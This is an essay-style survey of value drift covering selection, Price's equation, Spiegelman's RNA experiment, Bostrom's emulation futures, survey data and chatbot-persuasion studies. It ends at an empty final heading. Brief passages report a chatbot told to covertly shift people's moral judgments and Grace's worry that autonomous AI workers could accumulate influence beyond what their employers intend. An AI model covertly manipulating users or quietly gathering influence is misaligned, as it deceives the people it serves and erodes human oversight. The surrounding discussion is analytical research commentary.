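# Value Drift and the Durability of Human Values under Technological Change

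## What does it mean for a value to lose influence?

Value drift is change in the values of a person, a population, an institution or a machine that nobody chose on reflection. The term is common in writing on AI safety and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, but the phenomenon is much older. In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher calls change in values a constant of human history. One of his clearest examples is the moral standing of slaves and women, whom most societies long ranked below property-owning men. That view lost most of its influence over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Technology could speed up such change or create new ways for it to happen, because people may learn to edit, copy or build minds. *Predicting what future people value* treats the values of humanity's successors as a crucial factor in what a civilisation with advanced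 AI and space colonies would create.

A value may change, or the people who hold it may lose power while everyone's values stay the same. These two claims are easily confused with each other and with the claim that either would be bad, which the slavery case shows is not always true.

### What counts as a value

A value is a goal that a mind cares about across many situations, unlike a passing want such as thirst. Someone who puts loyalty to friends ahead of convenience at work, on holiday and in old age values loyalty. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) adopts a similar definition from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which adds that a value's importance is relative to that of other values. Schwartz's refined theory arranges nineteen values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite, so personal success sits across from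 the welfare of others. On this view, a value can lose influence just because a competing value gains it.

People value some things for their own sake and others for what they bring. Philosophers call the first kind of value final and the second instrumental. The distinction matters for forecasts because most of the agreement we see may be about instrumental values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that people with very different worldviews want health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for a wide variety of goals, so shared enthusiasm for them is weak evidence of shared final values. An instrumental value lasts as long as it is useful. Minds without bodies could stop caring about exercise and lose nothing that their ancestors wanted for its own sake. A more worrying possibility is that successors might value wealth and autonomy as much as humans do, but for ends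 that no human shares. An observer who looked only at instrumental values would then wrongly conclude that human values had survived.

People can also change their moral opinions without changing their final values. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, to use Forethought's example, only because they expect different consequences. New evidence could then bring them to agree without changing what either cares about. Danaher draws a related distinction between an abstract value and the concrete form people give it. A society can stay committed to justice for centuries while coming to think that justice requires progressive taxation. How much human values have changed over history therefore depends on how abstractly one describes them.

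A value priority is the weight a value gets against others in a particular judgment, and it can change much faster than the value itself. Rahman and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 200 American adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas and filled in a values questionnaire after each. Before writing about the second dilemma, three groups discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The prompt named no values and included an instruction not to recommend a decision. A fourth group read fixed considerations generated by the same models. Afterwards, the groups that had talked to a model scored 0.31 to 0.43 scale points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) higher than the readers on "personal focus", the weight given to one's own interests, including openness to change, relative to conformity, security and care for others. Most of the shift came from values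 such as achievement and power. By the third dilemma, which everyone faced without AI, the differences had shrunk to near zero.

So the participants' priorities shifted, but their values did not, as far as a questionnaire can measure. This is only partly reassuring, because a person who consulted a model before every important decision might live with the shifted priorities more or less permanently, and the people around them would find that hard to distinguish from a change of values. The experiment tested a single conversation, so it can't show whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

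A value is also distinct from the capacity that serves it. Detecting faces is a capacity, and a phone camera can do it without enjoying them. Enjoying faces is a preference, which a person could in principle lose while still seeing faces as well as ever. Empathy is partly both. Working out what other people feel is a skill, and swindlers can be good at it. Being moved by those feelings and wanting things to go well for others depend on what a person cares about. If the skill is useful, it may well last in conditions where the caring does not.

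### Caring less and controlling less

A value's influence is how much it shapes what happens. It depends on how much weight its holders give it and on their share of power. Suppose a country has 100 units of resources to spend, and people who love wild landscapes control 40 of them and devote half of those to keeping land wild. Wilderness then gets 20 units. That figure can fall if these people devote a smaller fraction of their resources to wilderness or if they control less.

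| Situation | Units that the holders control | Weight they give wilderness | Units spent on wilderness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Holders care less | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Holders control less | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Both at once | 20 | 25% | 5 |

Wilderness loses ten units whether the people who value it only care less or only control fewer resources, and nobody could tell from the land alone which had happened. A psychologist could tell, because a survey of people who had only lost control of resources would find them as devoted as ever. Evidence that people's values are stable is therefore weak evidence that those values will keep their influence.

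A value can lose influence without its holders becoming poorer. If the economy doubles to 200 units and all the growth goes to newcomers who are indifferent to wilderness, the holders still control 40 units and still spend 20 on wilderness, but wilderness's share of all spending falls from a fifth to a tenth. Whether the holders should mind depends on what they value. Someone who wants some wild land to exist still has what they had before, while someone who wants there to be no cruelty anywhere has the same budget to prevent it in an economy twice the size.

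Multiplying weight by share is a simplification because it assumes that power divides smoothly, as money does. Under majority rule, a value's supporters can go from deciding everything to deciding nothing when their share of the votes falls from 55 to 45 per cent. A small group with a veto can also have far more power than its share of the votes.

### Reflection, selection and lock-in

Writers use "value drift" in several ways. *Value Drift*, on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, applies the term to people and AI systems whose values change, "often in ways that weren't originally intended". EA Forum's *Value drift* is broader and covers any change in the values of an individual or community, so becoming wiser counts as drift. In *Is value drift net positive, net negative, or neither*, Marisa Jurczyk, who was studying the subject for an undergraduate thesis, describes both this broad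 use and a much narrower one, in which drift means becoming less motivated to do altruistic things. The narrow use makes drift bad almost by definition, while the broad one leaves no separate word for changes that a person would disown. Restricting the term to changes that nobody chose on reflection avoids both problems, but the definition then depends heavily on a blurry distinction between changes people chose on reflection and changes they didn't.

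A woman gives a tenth of her income to charity, moves to a city where none of her friends give, and gradually stops. Five years later she reads carefully about duties to strangers and concludes that she never owed the money. She reached this conclusion by reflection, but the move had already changed her. One could ask whether the woman of five years earlier, with the same books and the same time to think, would have reached the same conclusion. If so, the change looks like reflection that happened to come late; if not, it looks like drift that she later justified. No one can run that test on a real person, and the question is even harder to answer if a drug or a genetic change has altered her in the meantime.

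Selection is change in a population because some kinds of members copy, grow or gain resources faster than others. It can make a population's values drift even if no member's values change. The term is harder to apply to what the economist Robin Hanson calls "cultural drift", which happens when selection weakens. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises a 2024 talk in which he argued that evolution between cultures matters more than evolution within them, and that it has greatly weakened over the last couple of centuries because there are far fewer cultures and less famine and war to eliminate those that work badly. Change now happens within the remaining cultures. For example, a norm may spread through a culture because it is pleasant to adopt and easy to pass on, even though it harms the culture in the long run. This is selection if we are comparing norms, but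 drift in Hanson's sense if we are comparing cultures, since nothing removes the culture that goes wrong.

Lock-in is a point after which far fewer values have a real chance of guiding powerful actors. Drift can come first, and then the values that get locked in are ones that nobody chose. It can be hard to tell whether lock-in has happened. Suppose that a constitution commits a state to equality and that no one can amend it. The judges who apply it still have to decide what equality requires. Danaher notes that American judges in some constitutional cases have reasoned towards particular conclusions because they wanted to be on the "right side of history", meaning the side of values they expected to prevail later. If the word stays fixed while its application varies widely, the state has locked in little more than the word, because lock-in depends on how many different values could still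 guide the people in charge.

### Grace's question

Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about the long-run effects of AI, asks which kinds of values are likely to lose or gain influence in the future. Her candidates include selfish values, long-term values, values fixed by biology, and "far mode" values, which people express when they think about distant or abstract things. She asks because she doubts that present-day humans will keep control, although it seems they should, since they decide who is born and what gets built.

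Her largest worry is delegation. It is already hard to get a hired stranger to do exactly what you want rather than something close to it, and increasingly autonomous machines with potentially arbitrary goals are unlikely to make this easier. Even without a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, a large new class of capable artificial workers could gain small amounts of influence until the future was no longer the one their employers intended.

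Grace thinks brain emulation may be the most favorable case for human values. A brain emulation is a hypothetical computer copy of a particular human brain that thinks and acts as the person would. It would start out with that person's values, but its owner could run many copies of it or alter it. Grace expects its values to diverge from the person's before long, because an emulation economy would probably be highly competitive, and many ways of making one person more useful to another involve changing what that person wants.

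She also sees risks that don't involve machines. Until now, each generation has been genetically almost the same as the last, which has limited the erosion of basic human nature. Genetic technology could remove that limit, even if parents chose their children with care. Even if none of this happens, she argues, ordinary historical change would make the values of distant descendants as strange to people today as today's values would be to distant ancestors.

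Grace presents these as plausible considerations, without assigning them probabilities. They support different claims, since the delegation argument is about power and would hold even if no human ever changed their mind, while the genetic argument is about what people care about. Her appeal to history is weaker than it looks if, as Danaher and Forethought suggest, part of the apparent change in values was a change in how people applied the same values or in what they believed about the facts. Danaher answers the fair objection that nobody can predict future values by saying that a study of them should map the possible paths and help people plan, rather than forecast precisely. Grace asks for something in between, namely which kinds of values a given change would favour.

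### Four routes of change

A value can gain or lose influence through selection among minds, deliberate editing, learning and persuasion, or changed circumstances.

Selection mainly changes the share of power held by people with a given value. If people with one set of values have more children, run faster-growing firms, or have their emulations copied more often, those values spread without anyone being persuaded, and small differences in growth compound. Grace's artificial workers are an example of this once they exist and begin to gather resources.

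Deliberate editing changes the weights directly, through genes, drugs or alterations to a mind that runs on a computer. Whether the change counts as drift depends largely on who makes it. A woman who thinks hard about her short temper and takes a drug to cure it has changed on reflection. If her employer alters an emulation of her so that it stops missing its family, the result is drift from her point of view, however carefully the employer thought about it. Copying a mind can also introduce unintended differences, but error correction in digital storage can catch many of them.

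Learning and persuasion change what a mind does through experience, without altering its underlying machinery. The fading effect in Rahman, Sadek and Desai's experiment is a mild example. More directed attempts seem to last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgments did so for two weeks, while neutral chats changed nothing. They also cite a thirty-minute exercise aimed at values, whose effects were still detectable after four weeks. These periods are much shorter than the lifetime over which a value might count as lost, though neither result rules out larger effects from years of exposure. Machines can change this way too. An example from LessWrong is an AI system that starts to interpret its goals differently as it learns.

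Changed circumstances can alter a value's influence even when its holders care as much as before and control as much as before. Rahman and colleagues open their paper with someone weighing a better-paid job in another city against a partner who would rather stay. If employers allow remote work, that person can take the job without giving up the relationship. If all the good jobs move to one city, the same person with the same values may leave. Grace argues that institutions could have a similar effect. Selfishness and altruism are somewhat evenly matched inside most people, and everyone else, whether selfish or altruistic, has a reason to want the altruism to win, so better-designed institutions could keep tipping the balance that way. Such a shift might reverse if the institutions disappeared, unless people had by then grown used to it and come to care about different things.

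## How much do values change when minds are left as they are?

Of these four routes, only deliberate editing requires anyone to alter a mind. Selection, persuasion and changed circumstances have reshaped values throughout history, in people whose brains worked much like those of their ancestors. Those past changes are the baseline for judging any that genetic engineering or brain emulation might cause.

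### Changing what a value costs

Danaher and Henrik Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, have tried to explain how new tools change what people value. One of their examples is the stirrup. Without stirrups, a rider had to hold on by his own strength, which made him a poor fighter. The historian Lynn White argued that stirrups made mounted knights decisive in battle, that rulers supported the knights with large estates, and that norms of rank and chivalry developed from this system. In his account, values changed without anyone setting out to change them. Danaher and Sætra acknowledge that historians dispute how much of feudalism the stirrup can explain.

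Danaher and Sætra study what people believe to be good or right, and leave open whether those beliefs are correct. They count widespread, lasting changes in these beliefs, including changes in how people trade one value off against another. Their main cases are truth and trust.

It now takes less effort to find people who already agree with you but more to find out what is true, because there is far more to check and fake videos can pass tests that used to expose them. So someone who cares about both truth and belonging may drift towards belonging without ever deciding that truth matters less. Virtual reality could increase this drift by letting people spend their time in worlds that suit their beliefs.

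A tool can also substitute for a value. A visitor to a strange city once had to ask a passer-by for directions and hope for an honest answer, but now looks at a phone. The map is more reliable than most passers-by, but relying on it is different from trusting a person. Trusting someone partly means treating them as honest and competent, a form of respect that Danaher and Sætra think matters for its own sake. If machines supply all the practical benefits of trust, people may stop practising it and lose that respect too, which would mean that the final value of trust had depended on its instrumental value.

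Scarcity may have the opposite effect, since people often prize what has become hard to get. Danaher and Sætra point to online communities of rationalists, who spend a lot of time trying to avoid self-serving reasoning. Similarly, trusting a person when a machine would do the job might become a stronger sign of respect.

Their remaining mechanism is a shift in power, which can happen without anyone's values changing. Technology can displace the people who control access to something others value. Promoters of blockchains, which are shared digital records that no single bank keeps, say the technology removes the need to trust banks. Critics reply that users then have to trust whoever owns and understands the system. If fakes become common, people who can detect them may gain influence over everyone who still cares about truth.

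These mechanisms explain shifts in values better than they predict them. People should care less about truth as it becomes harder to find, but more as it becomes scarce. Danaher and Sætra, who describe their aim as imagining plausible futures, don't say which effect will be stronger, only that people may respond differently. Perhaps their most useful warning is that support for a value can outlive the original reason for it. People have often defended free speech as a way to reach the truth. If they came to defend it mainly as a way to express who they are, a survey would show steady support for free speech even though the concern for truth behind it had faded.

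### Farming and hierarchy

The historian Ian Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* that the way a society gets its energy largely determines which values do well in it. Foragers moved around and owned little, so they had limited use for ranks and tended to be egalitarian. Farming tied people to land that somebody could own, tax and defend, and it supported populations too large to run by informal agreement. This led to what Morris calls the "Old Deal", in which some people have a duty to command, others have a duty to obey, and things go well if everyone keeps to their part. Farming societies that accepted hierarchy could organise more people than those that didn't, and tended to outcompete them. The Old Deal was less useful in industrial economies and lost much of its appeal, especially as a basis for relations between men and women.

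If Morris is right, people with the same human nature can see kings as natural or as absurd, and economic conditions strongly influence which view prevails.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, likewise argues that the changes in values that came with farming followed to a significant degree from technology and economics. In his view, people didn't take up farming because they had grown fonder of slavery or more willing to risk disease. The average society of 1000 AD was very different from the average society of 10,000 BC, and he thinks the difference would have been less than half as large without technological and economic change.

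In an online discussion, someone responded to Garfinkel that vegetarianism has for centuries been much more common in India than in China, even southern China, where the climate and crops are closer to India's. Garfinkel accepts that such cultural differences can matter a great deal and last a long time, as Christianity in Europe and Islam in the Middle East have. He still expects technology to explain more over long enough periods, because the available technology makes some kinds of society more likely to arise and survive. But his argument depends on selection, and he adds that random drift might become more important if selection pressures weakened a lot.

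If values mostly follow the economy, persuading people to hold a value will do little to protect it once it no longer brings economic benefits. One of Garfinkel's correspondents agrees with him about the past but expects values to have more influence in future, as people gain more power to shape their surroundings at will.

### Four decades of surveys

Wealth alone doesn't decide values, and countries that grow rich together can still grow further apart. Income per head in both Hong Kong and Canada rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, Canadians' average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74, while the average in Hong Kong rose from 0.29 to 0.44. Both places became more accepting, but the gap between them grew by half.

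In 2024, Jackson and Medvedev published an analysis of the World Values Survey, which has run internationally since 1981. They used answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part more than once, and measured how far apart the countries' averages were on 40 questions asked in all seven waves. Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40. The spread grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61 per cent on euthanasia, and by 42 per cent on whether obedience is important in a child.

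Between the first and latest surveys in each country, for example, the share of people who named obedience as important in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan. Discussing these results in *World Value Drift*, Hanson notes that one factor accounts for 65 per cent of the variation, and that it closely tracks a scale running from obedience to the group to individual freedom. Countries diverged fastest on the questions most strongly related to this scale.

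Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, became more alike. The divergence slowed over time, and on the questions where it was fastest, most of it came in the first five waves. The eighth wave, scheduled for 2024 to 2026, should help show whether it has stopped.

It is less clear how much of this is change in final values, since opinions on divorce, for example, also depend on beliefs about its effects. The question about obedience comes closer to measuring a value. Another difficulty is that the survey interviews different people each time. A country's average can move a long way without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger ones replace them.

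### How stable is one adult?

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to separate these possibilities. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for twelve years. Most of the change was among Millennials, whom Leijen's university, VU Amsterdam, defines for this study as people born between 1980 and 1992. Older adults changed less, and the oldest generation, born between 1925 and 1945, did not change at all. Some values, including security and self-direction, became more important, while others, including power and stimulation, became less so. The importance of conformity and pleasure held steady.

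On this evidence, a society's values change largely because young adults are still forming their values, which they then carry through life. But Smallenbroek and Stanciu, in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (2024), reached a different conclusion using the same national panel. They followed a larger sample, 10,860 adults aged 25 to 70, over eleven years, and built their value scales and statistical models differently. They found few differences between generations, and found that individuals' values kept changing until late adulthood.

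The disagreement affects how durable we should expect values to be if technology greatly extends life. Fewer newcomers would replace the old, which would slow value change if adults' values barely change after their thirties, but slow it much less if they keep changing into old age.

Both teams described gradual change. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) similarly found that values and social attitudes were fairly stable and changed slowly, and that values seemed to influence attitudes more than attitudes influenced values. Attitudes to marriage and income equality had the most connections with values, while attitudes to foreigners and euthanasia had the fewest. The scarcity of connections for euthanasia is another reason not to infer too much about values from the international divergence over it.

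### Has selection on cultures weakened?

Hanson worries that too little now eliminates cultures that go wrong. He makes this case in "Beware Cultural Drift", an essay in *Quillette*, and in a podcast interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 235*). *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes a passage in which he compares cultures to species. Some features vary easily among the members of a species, while others define the whole species, and evolution can improve the second kind only when species compete with each other. Many small species therefore do better than a few large ones. By "culture" Hanson means the corresponding features of a society, which its members find hard to vary on their own.

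Hanson argues that selection among cultures has weakened as hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single culture that elites share across the world. The main pressure left is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect. Meanwhile, the environment changes very fast, with the world economy doubling in less than twenty years. People also admire activists who push for large cultural changes that, in his view, have little to do with what helps a culture survive.

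Jackson and Medvedev's results seem to conflict with part of Hanson's argument. If the world were merging into one culture, national values should have been converging since 1981, but on most questions they diverged. Hanson could reply that he is talking about elites, whereas the survey samples whole populations, and that most of the loss of variety happened before 1981. The growing likeness between neighbours may even support him, since it leaves fewer independent experiments than there are countries. Still, a theory of monoculture has to explain why Australians and Pakistanis have been moving in opposite directions on obedience.

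Some readers of Hanson's blog question whether "drift" is the right word. One points out that the change he describes has a direction and looks like what biologists would call selfish behaviour at a lower level. On this reading, stronger competition between cultures is only one remedy, and societies could also police harmful norms from above or enforce better ones among equals. Another reader thinks the idea is close to evolutionary mismatch, in which traits stop being useful because the environment has changed. If that is the main problem, more cultural variety would help only if some cultures happened to suit the new conditions.

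Hanson also expects falling populations to halt innovation. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects that this seems to treat technological progress as proportional to population, which the commenter calls obviously untrue. The reply in the same discussion is that the best models and data do show innovation falling as population falls. Even if that is correct, it leaves open whether cultural drift is causing populations to fall.

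Hanson's complaint is that modern values are bad at keeping cultures going, not that they are bad in themselves. Past selection between cultures favoured conquest as well as cooperation, and someone who values peace might accept some drift in exchange for less conquest. Hanson has since become a little more optimistic, provided that human-level AI or brain emulations arrive before the present civilisation falls. Their arrival might bring selection back, but it might not favour the values people hold now.

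### What a few minutes with a chatbot can do

These changes took decades or longer. In 2026, two teams reported experiments on the effects of a single conversation with a chatbot, and one team had told its chatbot to persuade participants.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong. The participants read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly or a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. They rated each act from 1 to 9 for how immoral it was and how much punishment it deserved. After each rating they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four of the conversations the chatbot tried, without saying so, to move the rating towards the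 middle of the scale. It argued for leniency if the person had given more than 5 and for strictness if they had given less. In the other four it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more.

| What the chatbot did | Participants | Immorality before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
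| Argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something neutral | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one. Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, which is plausible, but asking them directly would have given better evidence. Punishment ratings moved slightly right after the conversations. Two weeks later the overall effect had disappeared, although people the chatbot had urged to be stricter wanted more punishment than they had at the start.

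The two-week result is weaker than it looks. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a more moderate one next time, regardless of what happens in between. Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, this tendency (regression to the mean) would look just like successful persuasion. It can't explain the immediate effect, since high and low ratings in the neutral condition barely moved over five minutes. After two weeks, however, the high ratings in the neutral condition had fallen, while those the chatbot had argued down stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but the difference between the two sets of ratings had narrowed, which could happen if some of the persuasion wore off and regression made up for it.

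Another problem is that the control conversation was about cats, so it can't rule out that five minutes of thinking about the manager and his relative might moderate an extreme opinion without any persuasion.

Even if the whole effect is real, the experiment measured only opinions about particular acts. The chatbot was instructed to raise considerations such as motives and pressure when arguing for leniency. Someone who then judged the manager less harshly may have cared about fairness as much as before but thought of an excuse for him. To show that the value itself had changed, Teng and colleagues would have had to find that participants' judgments also changed in cases they had never discussed with the chatbot.

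Rahman and colleagues came closer to measuring values, because their questionnaire asked what matters to people in general. On average, all four groups began by putting more weight on social concerns than personal ones. Compared with people who only read a text, the three groups that used chatbots shifted towards personal concerns, and ended up putting more weight on them than on social ones. This effect was much shorter-lived, and had faded after a dilemma that took only about six minutes.

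In the raw ratings, concern for others hardly changed after people talked with the chatbots. Rahman and colleagues scored each value relative to a person's average rating, so a rise in some values automatically lowers the scores of the rest. A lower score for concern for others therefore doesn't show that people cared less. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may account for some of the effect.

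The two results are compatible. Teng and colleagues asked about the same acts again, and people can remember an argument about a particular act for two weeks. Rahman and colleagues asked about values in general after people had moved on to a different problem, when the considerations from the conversation were no longer fresh. To find out whether years of such conversations have a cumulative effect, researchers would need to ask the same people general questions about their values year after year, as in the Dutch panel, and randomly assign who used a chatbot regularly. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether chatbots had changed their users' values or attracted people whose values already differed.

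## Does competition remove values that cost their holders something?

Selection can remove a value without changing anyone's mind, unlike a chatbot, which has to talk to people to change what they care about. An equation from evolutionary biology helps show how fast selection can do this and what could prevent it.

### Price's equation

George Price, who had worked as a chemist and in computing before he took up evolutionary theory, published the equation in 1970. Suppose that every mind in a population gives some weight to leisure, and call that weight *z*. Let *w* be a mind's relative success, which is its share of the next round's population divided by its share of this one, so that *w* averages 1. Let Δ*z* be how much more weight a mind's copies give to leisure, on average, than the mind itself does. Writing E for an average over all the parents,

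change in E(*z*) = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the selection term. It is positive if minds that care more about leisure tend to be more successful, negative if they tend to be less successful, and zero if there is no such tendency. The other part, the transmission term, is the average change between parent and copy, weighted by the parent's success.

Each parent counts in the new population in proportion to its success, so the new average is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)). Subtracting the old average, E(*z*), leaves E(*wz*) − E(*z*) plus the transmission term, E(*w*Δ*z*). Because *w* averages 1, E(*wz*) − E(*z*) is the covariance of *w* and *z*.

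Price's equation is true by definition and predicts nothing on its own. Critics have compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that a child learning the game needs to know this. For values, the equation is mainly useful for separating selection from other sources of change. Persuasion, editing and copying mistakes belong to the transmission term, and the remaining change is selection.

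Gardner also lets some members of a population have more weight than others. If each mind is weighted by the resources it controls, and *z* is the fraction it spends on leisure, then the average of *z* is leisure's share of all spending. The equation then tracks the value's influence instead of how common it is.

Price showed that the selection term equals the variance of *z* multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best fits success against *z*. Selection therefore stops if everyone has the same values, or if having more of a value makes no difference to success on average.

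### A one per cent handicap

Suppose that 90 per cent of minds insist on a regular day of rest, and that this makes them copy 1 per cent less per round than the others. Here *z* is 1 for minds that rest and 0 for minds that don't. Every copy has the same attitude to rest as its parent, so the transmission term is zero. *The Price equation program* (2018) works through this case, in which the change in the share of one type is just the covariance.

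In the first round, the share of resting minds falls from 90 to about 89.91 per cent, a change too small for a survey to detect. Later rounds are easier to follow as a ratio of resting minds to other minds. The ratio starts at 9 to 1 and is multiplied by 0.99 each round, so after *n* rounds it is 9 × 0.99ⁿ to 1. It reaches 1 to 1 after about 219 rounds and 1 to 99 after about 676.

| Rounds | Share that rests | Time if a round takes 25 years | Time if a round takes a week |
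|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 77% | 2,500 years | 1.9 years |
| 219 | 50% | 5,475 years | 4.2 years |
| 400 | 14% | 10,000 years | 7.7 years |
| 676 | 1% | 16,900 years | 13 years |

With human generations, the value takes about as long to fall to half as people have had writing. A small handicap is unlikely to stay the same for that long, because farming, cities, factories and contraception have each changed which habits help people raise children. Keeping a day of rest might have become an advantage several times. With weekly copying, the same handicap nearly eliminates the value within thirteen years, perhaps before people agree that there is a problem.

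The size of the handicap matters as much as the speed of copying. A value that handicaps its holders by 10 per cent falls to half in 21 rounds of copying, or about five centuries if each round is a human generation.

The example assumes that the minds compete for shares of one population, that resting always puts a mind at some disadvantage, and that copies resemble their parents. No mind in the example makes a copying mistake, changes its opinion or treats anyone badly.

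### What Spiegelman's RNA lost

The best-known laboratory illustration of selection removing what is no longer needed used the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) put this RNA in a test tube with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it. Inside a bacterium, the RNA also has to carry instructions for the virus's coat and part of the enzyme, but in the tube it only had to be something the enzyme would copy.

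After twenty minutes the team moved a small sample to a fresh tube. They repeated this many times, gradually shortening the interval to five minutes to favour whichever strands finished copying first. The RNA could no longer produce infectious virus after the fourth transfer. By the 74th it had lost 83 per cent of its length and was making new copies 15 times as fast. Its shorter length explains only part of that speed. The new strands also took up raw material 2.6 times as fast as the old ones, which Mills and colleagues saw as a sign that the new strands worked better with the enzyme.

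Kaj Sotala retells this experiment in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), which has helped make it a standard warning about the future of values. In his version, 4,500 bases shrink to 220 in "74 generations". These were in fact 74 transfers, each spanning several generations, because each sample was less than a tenth of the mixture and the RNA had to double several times in every tube to keep up its numbers. The figure of 220 doesn't fit either, since 17 per cent of 4,500 is 765, and the measured molecular weight corresponds to roughly 500 bases. It probably comes from later experiments with smaller variants.

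The National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969* describes an earlier experiment. In 1965 Spiegelman passed the same virus's RNA through fifteen transfers, and at the end it was as infectious as RNA from the natural virus. In the later experiment the RNA lost that capacity within five transfers, so a good deal must depend on the conditions.

Sotala uses the experiment to argue that human traits depend partly on constraints. Fish that live in dark caves lose their eyes over thousands of years, because eyes use energy and no longer help. The sickle-cell gene is common where there is malaria, because a single copy protects against the disease, but elsewhere it is only a burden. Humans likewise tell stories, enjoy company and remain separate individuals partly because their bodies and surroundings have made these things useful or unavoidable. Technology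 removes such constraints. People may learn to join their brains together, hand their thinking over to software, rewrite their desires, or copy only the best workers. Sotala argues that anyone who declines one of these changes may lose to someone who accepts it, and that enough of them would leave something "no longer even remotely human".

Not every item on his list involves selection. He worries that people who can edit their desires will make themselves permanently blissful and do nothing else. That might well happen, but people who do nothing would leave few copies and gain few resources, so competition would work against them.

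The test tube is also an unusually simple environment. The experimenters supplied the enzyme, and strands gained nothing from dealing with each other. Minds in an economy have to bargain, cooperate and avoid being cheated, which could keep many social abilities useful. But a more complicated environment doesn't guarantee this. One of Sotala's readers mentions Tierra, a computer world of self-copying programs, in which the original program quickly shrank, then shrank further once parasites had evolved. Another reader points out that human development has so far moved towards more complexity instead.

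### Bostrom's two futures

Sotala took several of his examples from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose argument is more careful. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that evolution's record of producing consciousness, language and rising prosperity is weak evidence that it will go on producing good things. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, the survivors would still look back on a history of success. Even if progress up to now had been almost inevitable, the conditions that produced it might not last.

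One of those conditions is that people don't try to have as many descendants as they can. A man who wanted to would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. Human desires developed before contraception and no longer fit the modern world. Children also take many years to grow up. For both reasons, the economy has been able to grow faster than the population for a couple of centuries, so average incomes have risen.

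Brain emulation would remove the delay. A copy of an emulation starts as an adult, so a population of emulations could double in days, faster than any economy could grow. Unless something limited copying, average income would fall until most emulations could barely pay for the hardware they ran on. A guaranteed minimum income would soon bankrupt its funder if recipients could copy themselves freely. With incomes that low, emulations with expensive tastes could be unable to afford to copy themselves.

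Bostrom describes two ways this could go. In one, emulations begin to buy skills they used to have. An emulation pays an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then pays a language module, and finally an executive module that examines its goals and manages its life. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so standards spread, and minds that prefer to do their own thinking are at a disadvantage. The result could be a rich and intricate economy with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom fears this because there would be no one whose life could go well or badly, not because the minds would be made of silicon.

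He admits that human-sized bundles of abilities might be the most efficient, for instance if a mathematical module had to fit closely with a particular language module. But he sees no compelling reason to expect this, because the human brain evolved under limits on wiring and copying that would no longer apply.

In the other future, everyone remains conscious but nobody has any fun. Humour, love, games, art and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but the fittest mind of the future might do repetitive work without pause to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

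One objection is that much of what people and animals do looks wasteful and has survived anyway. A peacock's tail is a burden, and it persists because only a healthy peacock can grow and carry one. Play and poetry could last because they similarly demonstrate a mind's quality. Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. First, many natural displays serve to attract mates, which emulations wouldn't need. Second, lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make showing off even less useful. Third, wasteful displays often have no value in themselves, as in the potlatch ceremonies where Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

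The argument from play is the weaker of the two, because it assumes that efficient work would be joyless. Bostrom himself warns in *Superintelligence* (2014) against judging an emulation's happiness by how we would feel in its place (a blog reprinted the passage as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*). An emulation that loved its work might outperform one that put up with it. Love and art could then lose their influence without anyone being unhappy. Whether that would be a tragedy depends on whether a good life needs more than enjoyment.

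People who hold a costly value also won't necessarily die out. If property rights hold, they could keep everything they own while their share of a growing economy shrinks, like the wilderness lovers in the earlier example. Bostrom would still count this as a disaster, because their faster-growing rivals would have used up matter and sunlight that could have supported better lives. He also doubts that property rights would hold indefinitely against far more powerful neighbours, and those rights don't cover the parts of space nobody owns yet.

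### Would evolved minds want only descendants?

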